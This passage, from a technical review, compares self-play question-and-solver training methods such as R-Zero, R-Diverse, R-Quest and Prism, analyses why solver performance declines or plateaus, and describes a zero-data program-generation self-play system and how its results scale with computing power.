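|---|---|---|
| Without the history penalty | 49.62 | 49.88 |
| With the history penalty | 51.18 | 52.59 |

In the R-Diverse experiments, the penalty for repeating old questions added 1.56 points without replay and 2.71 with it, while replay alone added only 0.26. This is the experiments' best evidence that variety helps the solver, since replay alone can't explain the gain. The version with neither the penalty nor replay still compared solution programs within each batch, but it scored only 0.55 points above R-Zero. Avoiding old questions therefore seems to have mattered more than detecting reworded ones in the current batch.

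Mishra's tests of Prism's topic reward are weaker evidence. The reward's gains on MATH-500, 0.86 points without the restart from the solver and 1.90 with it, are too small to distinguish from noise on a test of that size. At its lowest weight, the reward did slightly worse than no topic reward.

### Other causes of the decline

R-Zero most likely fell below the untrained model because its pseudo-labels were wrong. By round ten, almost none of its majority answers to valid questions were correct, compared with more than half of R-Quest's. Training on wrong answers teaches a solver wrong methods. If the answers are correct but come from the same few exercises, the solver might forget other skills, but it seems more likely to stop improving than to get worse across seven benchmarks.

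Theorem proving offers a partial check on how much narrowing hurts the solver, because Lean verifies every proof. Without the Guide, Bailey and colleagues' questioner narrowed to long "or" statements, yet the solver kept proving new targets and was on course to prove only slightly fewer than the full system. However, this measure counts every target proved at least once, so it wouldn't fall if the solver forgot how to prove some of them.

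The timing is also consistent with only modest harm to the solver. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, R-Zero's questions lost most of their variety by round two, while the solvers in the other two teams' experiments kept improving until round three. Narrow practice may therefore help for a while, though this evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate runs.

The evidence that flawed questions hurt training is more direct, because repairing them in a fixed training set raised the solver's final average by 3.37 points. None of these papers reports a comparable experiment on repetition, in which one solver would train on questions from a few families and another on questions from many, with equal difficulty and correct answers in both sets.

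The solver could stop improving because its own answers lose variety. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, self-play brought essentially no lasting benefit when the solver's entropy collapsed, even though all the accepted proofs were correct. None of the R-Zero ablations holds the solver's entropy steady, so some of the effect attributed to repetitive questions could come from the solver's loss of variety.

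The base model may also limit how much the solver improves. R-Quest's best average rose only 0.28 points in the second five rounds, from 51.64 to 51.92. Its questions were mostly valid and much less concentrated than R-Zero's, but the solver still depended mainly on its own majority answers. If the solver rarely finds the right method for a kind of problem, taking a majority vote among its attempts won't provide that method.

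Yang and colleagues describe another way training can plateau. The questioner earns the highest reward for questions that the solver always answers correctly with tools and never without them. But the solver's answers with tools then all get the same reward, so it learns nothing more from them. Training stalls with both models at their best possible scores.

### Larger models

The long R-Zero runs cover only small models, from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues found that performance eventually declined at every size, but later in larger models. The smallest model peaked after the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds.

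Li, He and colleagues extended the comparison to an 8-billion-parameter model. On the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 in its best round to 42.9 in round five, almost back to the untrained score. On the larger model it fell only from 54.7 to 53.1, still about four points above the untrained score of 49.18. R-Diverse beat R-Zero's best result by 1.77 points on the larger model, compared with 3.52 on the smaller one.

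This might mean that narrow questions harm larger models less, or that larger models write fewer flawed questions and more accurate labels. Their decline might also just take longer than five rounds to develop. R-Quest tested models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Prism tested one with 4 billion, so their results can't show which explanation is right. They are also weak evidence about models many times larger, which might write a wider range of problems from the start.

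### A loop that improves with more computing

One recent self-play system does improve steadily with scale, though its models are far smaller than R-Zero's. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two untrained networks. The questioner, called the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs each program, and the solver learns to predict its output one byte at a time. One example program prints 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on.

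This set-up removes two of R-Zero's problems. Every string of instructions is a valid program, and its output is always the correct answer. The solver so can't train on a wrong pseudo-label, although a program can still produce random bytes that nobody could predict.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered a reward for sequences that are hard to predict, but adding random bytes makes a sequence harder without making it more useful. They instead reward sequences that would move the solver's weights along the same lines as its recent learning:

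reward = |gradient · scaled change in weights|

The gradient gives the direction in which the solver's error on the sequence changes fastest. The change in weights covers the second half of training so far. Suppose the solver had two weights, learning had changed the first by 3 and left the second unchanged, and the scaling made no difference. A sequence with a gradient of (2, 0) would score 6, and one with a gradient of (0, 2) would score 0. A sequence that the solver had nearly mastered might have a gradient of (0.1, 0) and score 0.3.

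This reward does not directly penalize repetition. It scores programs one at a time, so two copies of a good program both earn a high reward, and it favours programs that resemble what the solver has already been learning. Several other parts of the system help to keep the programs varied:

- A KL penalty keeps the questioner close to a fixed distribution that chooses instructions uniformly at random. In Huang and colleagues' formula for R-Zero, the reference moves with the questioner.
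- Each training batch includes programs drawn at random from all earlier rounds.
- Some new programs are small mutations of earlier ones. The system sorts successful programs into up to 36 groups by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, and keeps the best eight in each. It then chooses a group at random before choosing a program to mutate, so a rare kind of program has as good a chance as a common one.

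The stored rewards also shrink by 3% each round, which lets newer programs replace old favourites.

The researchers tested the solver on text, images, music, speech, DNA and other data that it had never trained on. Its prediction error fell with computing power *C* roughly as

error = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵅ

where *E* is the lowest error the curve approaches. Training on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. The questioner also found programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within 512 rounds, while a search of 164 million random programs found none of these.

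The curve includes a result only if no result with the same or less computing had an equal or lower error. A run that got worse would drop out, so the curve does not show that every run keeps improving. Cowsik and colleagues provide better evidence by training new solvers on programs saved from different stages. Collections that extended to later stages contained more learnable structure and led to better predictions on the other data. But each collection combined programs from 16 points in training, so the test can't show how varied the questioner's output was at any one time.

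The researchers tested changes to the reward but did not remove the KL penalty, replay or mutation separately. One result suggests that these parts could matter a good deal. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each batch, the system still kept about three quarters of its advantage over random programs on text, and more than a third on images. Shuffling breaks the link between a program and its reward but leaves replay and mutation in place.

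All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Qwen3-4B-Base. They were trained without real data, but the researchers used prediction error on real text and DNA to choose several settings, including the strength of the KL penalty, which encouraged the questioner to keep writing a broad range of programs.
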